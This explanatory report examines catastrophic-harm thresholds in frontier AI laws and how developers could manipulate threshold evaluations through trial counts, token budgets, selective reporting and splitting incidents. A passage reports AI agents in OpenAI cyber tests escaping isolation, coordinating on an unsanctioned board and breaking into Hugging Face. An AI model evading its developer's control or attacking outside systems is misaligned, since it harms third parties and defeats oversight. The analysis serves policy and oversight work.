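# Numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk in frontier AI regulation, and how they can be manipulated

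## What a numerical risk threshold is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and several governments now regulate them using numerical thresholds. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Others are based on the size of the catastrophe that lawmakers want to prevent, usually measured in deaths or dollars. A law with the second kind of threshold can specify exactly how much harm counts as a catastrophe without specifying how probable the catastrophe must be before anyone has to act.

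California's SB 53, for example, became law in September 2025 and concerns the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The statute's text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't specify how probable such an incident must be. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't define either word. One developer may put the chance of such an incident at one in a hundred per year and another at one in ten million, and both have to decide whether that chance is material without a numerical threshold to compare it with.

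In safety engineering, risk means the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for safety standards, has much the same one. The general management standard ISO 31000 is looser and counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including gains. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 that 50 people die, for example, has the same expected toll as a yearly chance of one in a million that 50,000 people die, which is 0.05 deaths a year. A measure of severity alone cannot distinguish a one-in-1,000 chance of 50 deaths from a one-in-a-billion chance of 50 deaths.

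### Four kinds of threshold

People in AI policy use the word "threshold" for at least four different things.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for its category of models with "systemic risk". Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some precautionary measures. Computation is easy to measure, and a company can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor and worsening proxy for danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body supported by the large developers, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms now let developers build high-risk systems with less computation than experts once expected. *The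 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, advised against using a compute threshold alone.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safety measures. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, sets its "High" level for cyberattacks at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling them, including by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Koessler and colleagues treat capability thresholds as the key trigger for additional safety measures, including a pause. Ability is a better indicator of risk than computation, and testers can evaluate it more reliably than they can estimate risk. But a capability threshold doesn't account for how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are or how well society has prepared.

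A harm threshold is a size of loss with no probability attached, such as the 50 people or $1 billion in SB 53. Koessler and colleagues do not assign it a function because they treat it as one of the two parts of a risk threshold, not as a separate kind. They do criticize companies for setting capability thresholds in a similar way, mostly asking whether a model *could* cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that is, which can make the thresholds too strict.

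A risk threshold limits estimated risk by stating both a severity and a probability or frequency. Koessler and colleagues propose a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. As an invented example, X might be $1 billion and Y might be 0.1 percentage points per year. The period matters because a chance of one in 1,000 per year comes to about one in 100 over a decade. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used such limits for decades. For AI, Koessler and colleagues call the risk threshold the ideal way to determine when safety measures are necessary, "though immature", because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. For now, they recommend that a company first decide what risk is acceptable, then build a risk model (a map of the steps from a model's abilities to a harm),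 and work back to the level of ability at which the risk would become too great. The company then uses that level as the capability threshold for its daily decisions, with the risk estimate as one consideration among several.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. OpenAI's 2023 framework called levels of capability "risk thresholds". The Frontier Model Forum's brief on thresholds describes a risk threshold as typically having both a likelihood and a magnitude, but three months later the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) used the phrase "likelihood or severity". With "or", SB 53's figure for deaths would count as a risk threshold, although it doesn't limit probability.

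SB 53 combines three kinds of threshold, none of which is a risk threshold. It uses a compute threshold to determine which models it covers and a harm threshold to define which risks it addresses. It also requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

### The Seoul commitments

The voluntary pledges that sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 already left each developer to set its own thresholds. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, and more joined later. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also archived by AGORA, they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, take advice from their home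 governments where appropriate, and monitor how close each model came to them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The commitments let a company base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors. The only condition was that it be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Most companies chose capabilities, but their thresholds have often fallen short of that condition. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable"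 without defining them in measurable terms.

Companies also set their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three developers handle cyber thresholds. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", so the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 framework has no cyber threshold. An earlier version had postponed the decision, and the new one dropped the category.

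### The five parts of a threshold

Any threshold has five parts: the quantity measured, the limit, the method of measurement, the party who measures, and the consequence of crossing the limit. The other four parts can decide the outcome as easily as the limit can, but public argument tends to focus on the limit.

Anterola and colleagues, for example, propose a common minimum threshold for cyber ability, based on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The quantity is the share of trials in which a model completes the whole attack, and the line is anything above zero. The method fixes the testing software, the number of trials and a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Crossing the line triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 crosses it, having completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials.

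Now suppose that GPT-5.5, its users and its safeguards all stay exactly as they are, so that the risk stays the same too.

The quantity a threshold measures matters because two models can score the same on one reasonable measure and differ widely on another. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, so a rule that set the line at an average of 24 steps would let both pass. But Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 out of 10 trials, three times GPT-5.5's rate.

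Moving the threshold has the more obvious effect. If a model had to succeed in half its trials to cross it, GPT-5.5 would fall below. Mythos Preview would also fall below based on an April 2026 evaluation, in which it succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, but would cross based on a more recent one, in which it succeeded in 6.

A developer can also influence the result through the choice of token budget and number of trials. Success on this test rises steadily with the token budget, by up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and shows no sign of levelling off, so a model with no successes at one budget may complete the attack at a larger one. If a model's true success rate is 20 percent, ten trials will show no success about 11 percent of the time, and three trials will show none about 51 percent of the time. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent a single lucky trial from deciding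 the verdict by requiring the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to exceed zero. But with the type of interval they choose (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end exceeds zero as soon as one trial succeeds, so one success is still enough, and a developer who runs fewer trials has a better chance of seeing none. Most of the protection comes from their requirement that the number of trials be fixed in advance.

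The last component is the party who measures. Suppose the quantity, the line and the written method stay as proposed, and the developer runs the test in private. If the true success rate is still 20 percent, a developer who repeats the ten-trial series seven times has a better than even chance of getting at least one series with no successes, and it can report that one if it is allowed to choose. An outside tester who has to publish every series would report that the model had crossed the line.

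Changing the consequence does not affect whether a model has crossed the threshold. But the more a consequence burdens a developer, the more the developer has to gain from changing the other four parts. Koessler and colleagues describe consequences that range from notifying the board of directors to stopping a release. Under SB 53, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the state can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework but not for missing any standard that all developers share.

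### Who holds the information

In practice, the developer usually does the measuring, and only a few companies are in that position. The exact number depends on how a frontier model is defined, and there is no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several in current use. The Seoul signatories used the term for models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so their threshold rises as models improve. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, though a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change it. The act's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

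Frontier AI companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders mostly know what the companies publish, which rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Some of this secrecy is legitimate because the details can be commercially valuable or useful to attackers, and SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents on such grounds. When a company admits outside assessors, it usually does so under a private contract and can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the findings are released.

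Companies also lack some of the information needed to estimate risk. Governments hold the intelligence about who might attempt an attack, with what skill, and where society is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues give this as one reason why estimates of AI risk are so poor. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may also have little idea what people do with it. A good estimate of probability would therefore need information from both governments and developers, while a test of capability needs only the developer's. That may be part of the reason why capability thresholds have become the most common kind, but relying on them also leaves the developer in control of most of the information an outsider would want to check.

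### What counts as manipulation

A company that must stay below a risk threshold benefits from a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will exploit the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimation to get the results they desire, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Manipulation here means choosing methods, inputs, definitions or timing so that the measured risk falls below the threshold without reducing the actual risk. It does not include honest mistakes or lower measurements that result from making a model safer.

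The term covers conduct that ranges from defensible to fraudulent, and the network test can illustrate most of it. Suppose that experts would accept any of several token budgets, and the developer picks the smallest because it is the most likely to produce zero successes. This favours the developer, but the choice is defensible, and readers can allow for it if the report states the budget. The choice is harder to defend if the developer tries all the budgets and settles on the smallest after seeing successes at the larger ones, even if every sentence in the report is true. Running seven series and reporting one as though it were the only one is concealment, and deleting two successes from the logs is fraud.

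SB 53 prohibits some of these practices. It forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Falsifying logs plainly violates this rule. Reporting only one of the seven series probably does too, but using a small budget and openly stating it probably does not.

Cases in the middle are the hardest for an outsider to judge, because a choice made for its result and a choice made for sound technical reasons can produce the same documentation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a similar problem when companies revise their own frameworks. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, observers cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days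 of any material modification to a framework. Whether that requirement covers choices such as a token budget or a number of trials depends on how much of the method the developer wrote into the framework.

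## The death and damage figures in AI laws and bills

American lawmakers have mostly copied their definitions of an AI catastrophe from one another. California's SB 53 sets the thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. By October 2026, the same figures were also in a federal bill and a draft that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. California uses them to determine what a company must write about and report, and the two federal texts also use them to determine when the government may stop a model.

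### Where the figures come from

| Text | People | Damage | What depends on the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | Safety duties and a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, California, mid-2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Disclosure and reporting |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Disclosure and reporting |
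| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Safety duties and a ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Disclosure and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, federal bill (July 2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, not counting lost equity value | Disclosure, reporting, outside assessment, and a power to suspend a model |
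| AEGIS Act, Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Disclosure, reporting, outside assessment, and a court order to halt a model |

Nobody seems to have recorded why California chose a threshold of 50 people, or why it doubled its damage figure between SB 1047 and SB 53. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it selected models by their size and cost, but he did not object to its $500 million damage figure. The closest thing to an explanation comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI legislation closely. He calls the thresholds a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher.

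New York's amendments to the RAISE Act show why the figures make little sense apart from the duties. The amendments halved the number of people who must be harmed for a disaster to meet the definition, so the definition now covers more disasters. But they also rewrote the act based on California's text and removed the ban on deployment, so the obligation is weaker than before.

The figures reached Congress in the same way. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill came out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, had described the reporting duties in that proposal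 as similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would displace much of the state legislation it grew from. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a related Illinois statute, SB 315, as the targets of the bill's pre-emption clause.

### SB 53's definition, phrase by phrase

California's codified law, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a loss above either figure. The loss must come from a "single incident" in which the model does one of several listed things. A case that fails any of these conditions falls outside the definition, however many people die.

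SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" but defines neither adjective, so a court would probably look to other areas of law. In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would anticipate it, and the test sets no minimum probability. "Material" has a closer parallel in securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude. If a California court borrowed this test, a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not. The court would still have to decide which combinations of probability and magnitude are enough.

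A model can **"materially contribute"** to a harm without being its main cause, but SB 53 does not specify how large the model's share must be. If a model saved a would-be poisoner six months of work that he could have done without it, experts might disagree about whether that was a material contribution. The statute separately excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", which repeats the condition without clarifying it. Another exclusion covers information that is publicly available elsewhere.

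**"Single incident."** The figures apply to one incident at a time, and the definitions do not explain where one incident ends and another begins.

**The listed conduct.** A loss counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft. If a gang closely directs a model through an attack on hospital networks and 60 patients die, the deaths don't count unless the model also evaded its developer's or user's control. The gang's direction is meaningful human oversight, and the weapons clause doesn't cover cyber weapons. Sixty deaths from bad medical advice wouldn't count either, because an honest error is not one of the listed crimes.

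The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes the first gap. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Anthropic's draft is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's report on the leaked text, lists only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control as grounds for halting a model. By that account, a chemical attack carried out with a model's help could kill thousands without providing grounds to halt the model. The three grounds match three of the four dangers in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework on which the company based the draft. The fourth is the automation of AI research, which Anthropic says could amplify the other three.

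The quantities are also poorly defined. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so whether an event crosses the threshold can depend on a dispute over which victims' injuries were serious. It counts damage to "tangible or intangible property" without specifying whether that includes a fall in a company's share price. The FRONTIER Act expressly excludes such falls, which could matter a great deal after an attack on a listed company.

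### What each definition triggers

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk gives no probability, but this does limited harm because the definition mostly determines what developers must write about. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. A developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible still has to publish the framework. The act gives the state no power to halt a model for being too risky.

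SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, and some of these can fall well below the law's death and damage figures. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another is a loss of control over a model that causes a death or any bodily injury, so a single injured person is enough. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or tampering with them, is reportable if it leads to the same kinds of harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

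The FRONTIER Act widens the reporting duty to cover loss of control and unauthorised access to weights, even without any injury. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has occurred. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This restricts less than the word "imminent" suggests, because a risk can be present for years before any harm occurs. Read literally, the definition already covers a model with a steady one percent chance per year of killing more than 50 people, provided that one percent is material. A judge might well insist that "imminent" mean something more, but the definition would offer little support for that reading.

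The Secretary would have to state the factual basis for an order in writing. If the Secretary had published relevant methods, staff would first have to apply them to the model, and those methods could include a numerical probability even though the bill does not. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Trahan's office says the developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. Suppose a government adviser puts the chance of a qualifying attack at two percent a year and the developer puts it at 0.01 percent. The hearing could establish whose method was better, but if the probability lay between the two estimates, the bill would not settle whether the model should stay suspended.

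Probability appears in another part of the bill. Outside assessors must judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. This is closer to a risk threshold than anything in SB 53, but it sets no fixed limit, because the tolerable risk rises with the expected benefits. A developer whose model fails could therefore either reduce the risk or raise its estimate of the benefits, for example by counting more of the medical discoveries that the model may speed up. If the assessor accepted the higher estimate, the model could pass with its risk unchanged.

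Anthropic's draft would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a loss above either figure, CNA reports. The draft would bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that a criminal group follows a model's instructions for making and releasing a chemical agent. Forty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the damage to buildings and equipment comes to $900 million. The event reaches 80% of SB 53's casualty threshold and 90% of its damage threshold, but it meets neither, and SB 53 has no rule for adding them. The developer would have to report even one injury caused by a loss of control of the model, but it would not have to report these deaths as a critical safety incident, because nobody lost control of the model or stole its weights.

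The event would cross the threshold if 11 of the survivors had serious injuries, bringing the total to 51 people. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed none would also cross it. Exactly 50 would not be enough, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at "more than 50", although Trahan's office writes "50+" in its summary of the FRONTIER Act. A developer with something to lose would therefore have good reason to dispute whether the eleventh injury counts.

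The result also depends on whether the risk is assessed before or after the attack. Beforehand, an analyst might have expected such an attack to kill about 40 people, but given it a one-in-four chance of killing more than 50. The developer's framework should then treat the danger as a catastrophic risk if the chance that an attack happens and kills more than 50 people is material, even though the actual attack killed fewer. The death toll of one attack is weak evidence about whether a catastrophic risk existed beforehand.

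Suppose a model carries out twenty cyberattacks without human oversight, each causing $60 million of damage. Together they cost $1.2 billion, but each one alone reaches only six percent of the damage figure. A prosecutor could plausibly call them a single incident if one group launched all twenty over a weekend through the same software flaw, but that argument would be hard to make if twenty unconnected gangs each launched one over the course of a year. Yet the second pattern may reveal more about the model, because it suggests that attacks of this size have become routine for anyone with access to it.

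The single-incident rule excludes losses that accumulate across separate incidents. A developer can also keep the total below the threshold, without preventing any damage, by describing one campaign as a series of separate events. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not prevent this, because neither defines "incident" by a common attacker, method or period.

The third case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No source puts the damage near $1 billion. The law firm Baker Botts wrote in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed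 by the leading laboratories had caused losses above that figure or widespread deaths.

On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that without $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths the attack "would not trigger anything", although any reasonable person would want such an attack reported. He is nearly right about SB 53. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, both of which are on the law's list of conduct, but the loss was too small and nobody was hurt. Only the clause on deception might cover the attack. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception for tests might not apply. Someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely broke its rules, and that they did so in a way that revealed materially increased catastrophic risk.

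His claim does not hold for the reporting duties in the two federal texts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control is reportable without any injury or minimum damage, and it would be hard to argue that OpenAI kept control of agents that attacked another company. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the company's draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If he is right, the Hugging Face attack would be reportable under that draft too.

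Mowshowitz's objection applies with more force to the power to halt a model. Even so, the FRONTIER Act does not require the government to wait for a billion dollars of damage. The Secretary could treat the break-in as evidence that a similar group of agents might do far more harm next time. The bill does not specify how probable the larger attack must be for that evidence to suffice.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

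Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October 2026. Much of the criticism came from people who usually support AI safety legislation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft had made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Mowshowitz objected to the whole bargain in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi, writing that Congress would override important state laws and get some transparency but little enforcement in return.

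Mowshowitz was also disappointed that the figures had not changed, though this was a smaller part of his criticism. He thought complaints about high thresholds had always been valid, and that the summer's incidents had removed the political reasons for accepting high thresholds.

Cimino replied that the threshold in the draft came "directly from existing standards in California law". He added that it would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. But he conceded that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" to make the national standard as strong as possible.

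He is right about where the figures came from, and Anthropic had itself endorsed SB 53, but the figures' origin does little to justify their new use. California lets a developer leave dangers below the figures out of certain documents, whereas the draft would prevent a court from halting a model at all because of such dangers. Figures chosen for deciding what a developer must document may be poorly suited to limiting a court's powers, which California's legislature did not have to consider when it passed SB 53.

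The death and damage figures cannot explain why the critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, because it uses the same ones for its own power to suspend a model. One important difference is when a court gets involved, which does not depend on the figures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order and defend it afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the government would have to persuade a judge first. Cimino defends the court's role as a guard against abuse, though he accepts that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz thinks the danger of irreversible harm calls for stopping the model first and arguing later.

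Cimino's assurance about the government's other tools is harder to assess. CNA reports that the draft would forbid any other agency to suspend a model, while Cimino maintains that it would not replace national security authorities or export controls. Both statements could be true, depending on how the draft separates a suspension from the use of those other powers. Hashim's claim that the draft would make blocking harder depends largely on this distinction. The government acted without a dedicated statute in June 2026, when, CNA notes, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

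Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with offering more than other frontier laboratories had. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in the government's power to make rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. He thought someone who took safety seriously but distrusted the executive might want to limit those powers, because they are the ones a president could most easily use against an AI company he disliked. He thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in giving auditors access to information. But political support for safety rules had grown since July, and he thought a new bill should go further than the old one.

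Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, but on the figures Cimino offered only continued dialogue. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an outline for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one of the outline's five rules would let the government block the training or operation of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Under such capability thresholds, the government would not have to show that a particular number of people might die, although somebody would still have to decide which capabilities were dangerous enough. Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, a considerable change from the October draft.

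Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only less stringent state laws, require reports of more kinds of incident, and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. They mention no change to the bill's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed a caucus to help write AI bills. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban would need a workable definition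 of superintelligence instead of a threshold for deaths or damage.

### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act regulates the same companies without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on matters such as public health and safety. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and requires the provider to notify the European Commission.

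A provider whose model passes the compute threshold may submit evidence that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the first argument. A US developer whose model falls under SB 53's compute threshold has no comparable opportunity to contest its coverage, though the consequences of being covered are also lighter.

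The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses how much risk is acceptable. Providers may sign it to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They write their own acceptance criteria for each danger, which must include measurable tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. They may add estimates of the probability or size of harm. They must also leave a safety margin, explain why their criteria are appropriate, and hold back or restrict a model that doesn't meet them.

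Under the Code, a provider could not dismiss the chemical attack because it killed 40 people rather than 51, or escape the rules by dividing a billion dollars of damage into twenty parts, because the Code has no such cutoffs. A provider's duty to report serious incidents can begin with a single death. However, two providers with equally dangerous models can adopt different criteria, and one may release its model while the other holds back. The EU's AI Office can question a provider's reasoning, but the Code sets no common figure that the office could enforce. Signatories also choose their criteria with a good idea of how their next models are likely to score, while a developer in California has to work around a threshold set by the legislature.

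## Setting an acceptable probability

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a frequency limit for nearly the same disaster as the one in SB 53. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) proposes treating an accident that kills 50 people or more in a single event as intolerable if its estimated frequency is "more than one in five thousand per annum". If SB 53 had such a limit, a yearly chance of one in a hundred would clearly be too high and one in ten million clearly low enough.

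### Where the British limit comes from

HSE based its figure on a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where major industrial installations stood near people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to the surrounding population, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE used that level of risk as the basis for its criterion. The government was judging a familiar kind of hazard, and AI regulators have no similar precedent to work from.

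The limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as a pipeline or all the chemical plant that one company controls at one location. HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It may not be valid for an AI model that helps a stranger poison a city either, since that danger differs from a chemical works at least as much as a stadium crush does.

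HSE also describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, not as rigid benchmarks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, told inspectors how to assess chemical sites. The guidance noted that Britain had adopted no other criterion for accidents with many deaths. It added that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely "societally based", meaning risks that were a concern only because many people might die at once. Inspectors could use the number to decide how much analysis to expect from a site, but a company that exceeded it did not automatically have to close.

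### Limits on the risk to one person

HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. It usually asks for no further action on broadly acceptable risks. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and people put up with them for some benefit, expecting them to be kept as low as reasonably practicable.

The upper boundary for an individual's risk of death is one in 1,000 per year for workers and one in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is one in a million per year for both groups. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, which is about a twentieth of the limit.

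Limits like these would do very little to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the danger is spread over so many people. Suppose a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 300,000 people in a country of 340 million. The expected toll is 300 deaths a year, so the average person's annual risk of death rises by slightly less than one in a million. That is broadly acceptable by HSE's standard for individual risk. HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society would reject, so it has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once.

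### Accidents that kill many people

The 50-death criterion is one point on a diagram that safety engineers call an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. HSE's withdrawn guidance extends the point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. Since 50 multiplied by one in 5,000 is 0.01, the line is:

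F(N) = 0.01 / N

The limit is therefore one in 1,000 per year for accidents that kill ten or more, and one in 50,000 for those that kill 500 or more.

Suppose a site could have three kinds of accident. One kills 10 people and happens once in 2,000 years on average, another kills 60 and happens once in 10,000 years, and the worst kills 300 and happens once in 20,000 years. To plot the curve, an analyst takes each number of deaths and adds up the frequencies of all the accidents that kill at least that many people.

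| Deaths | Accidents per 100,000 years that kill at least this many | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 + 10 + 5 = 65 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 20 |
| 300 | 5 | 3.3 |

The site meets the limit at 50 deaths but exceeds it at 300. A single maximum frequency in SB 53 for disasters that harm more than 50 people would miss this kind of problem. Two models could be equally likely to cause a disaster above the threshold, even if a disaster from one would probably kill 60 people and a disaster from the other might kill a million. The British line, if extended, would permit a disaster with a million deaths only once in 100 million years, though HSE did not design it for losses on that scale.

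The slope of the line depends on whether one large accident is judged worse than many small ones with the same total toll. With a slope of −1, a tenfold larger accident has to be ten times rarer, so neither gets extra weight. A slope of −2 would require it to be a hundred times rarer, so the limit for 500 deaths would be one in 500,000 instead of one in 50,000.

In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed weighting a large accident somewhat more heavily than small ones with the same total deaths. It suggested a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Used as an exponent, this coefficient makes one accident with 100 deaths count as 100^1.2, or about 251 deaths, while a hundred accidents with one death each still count as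 100. The committee wanted to give the industry a reason to reduce the potential for catastrophe.

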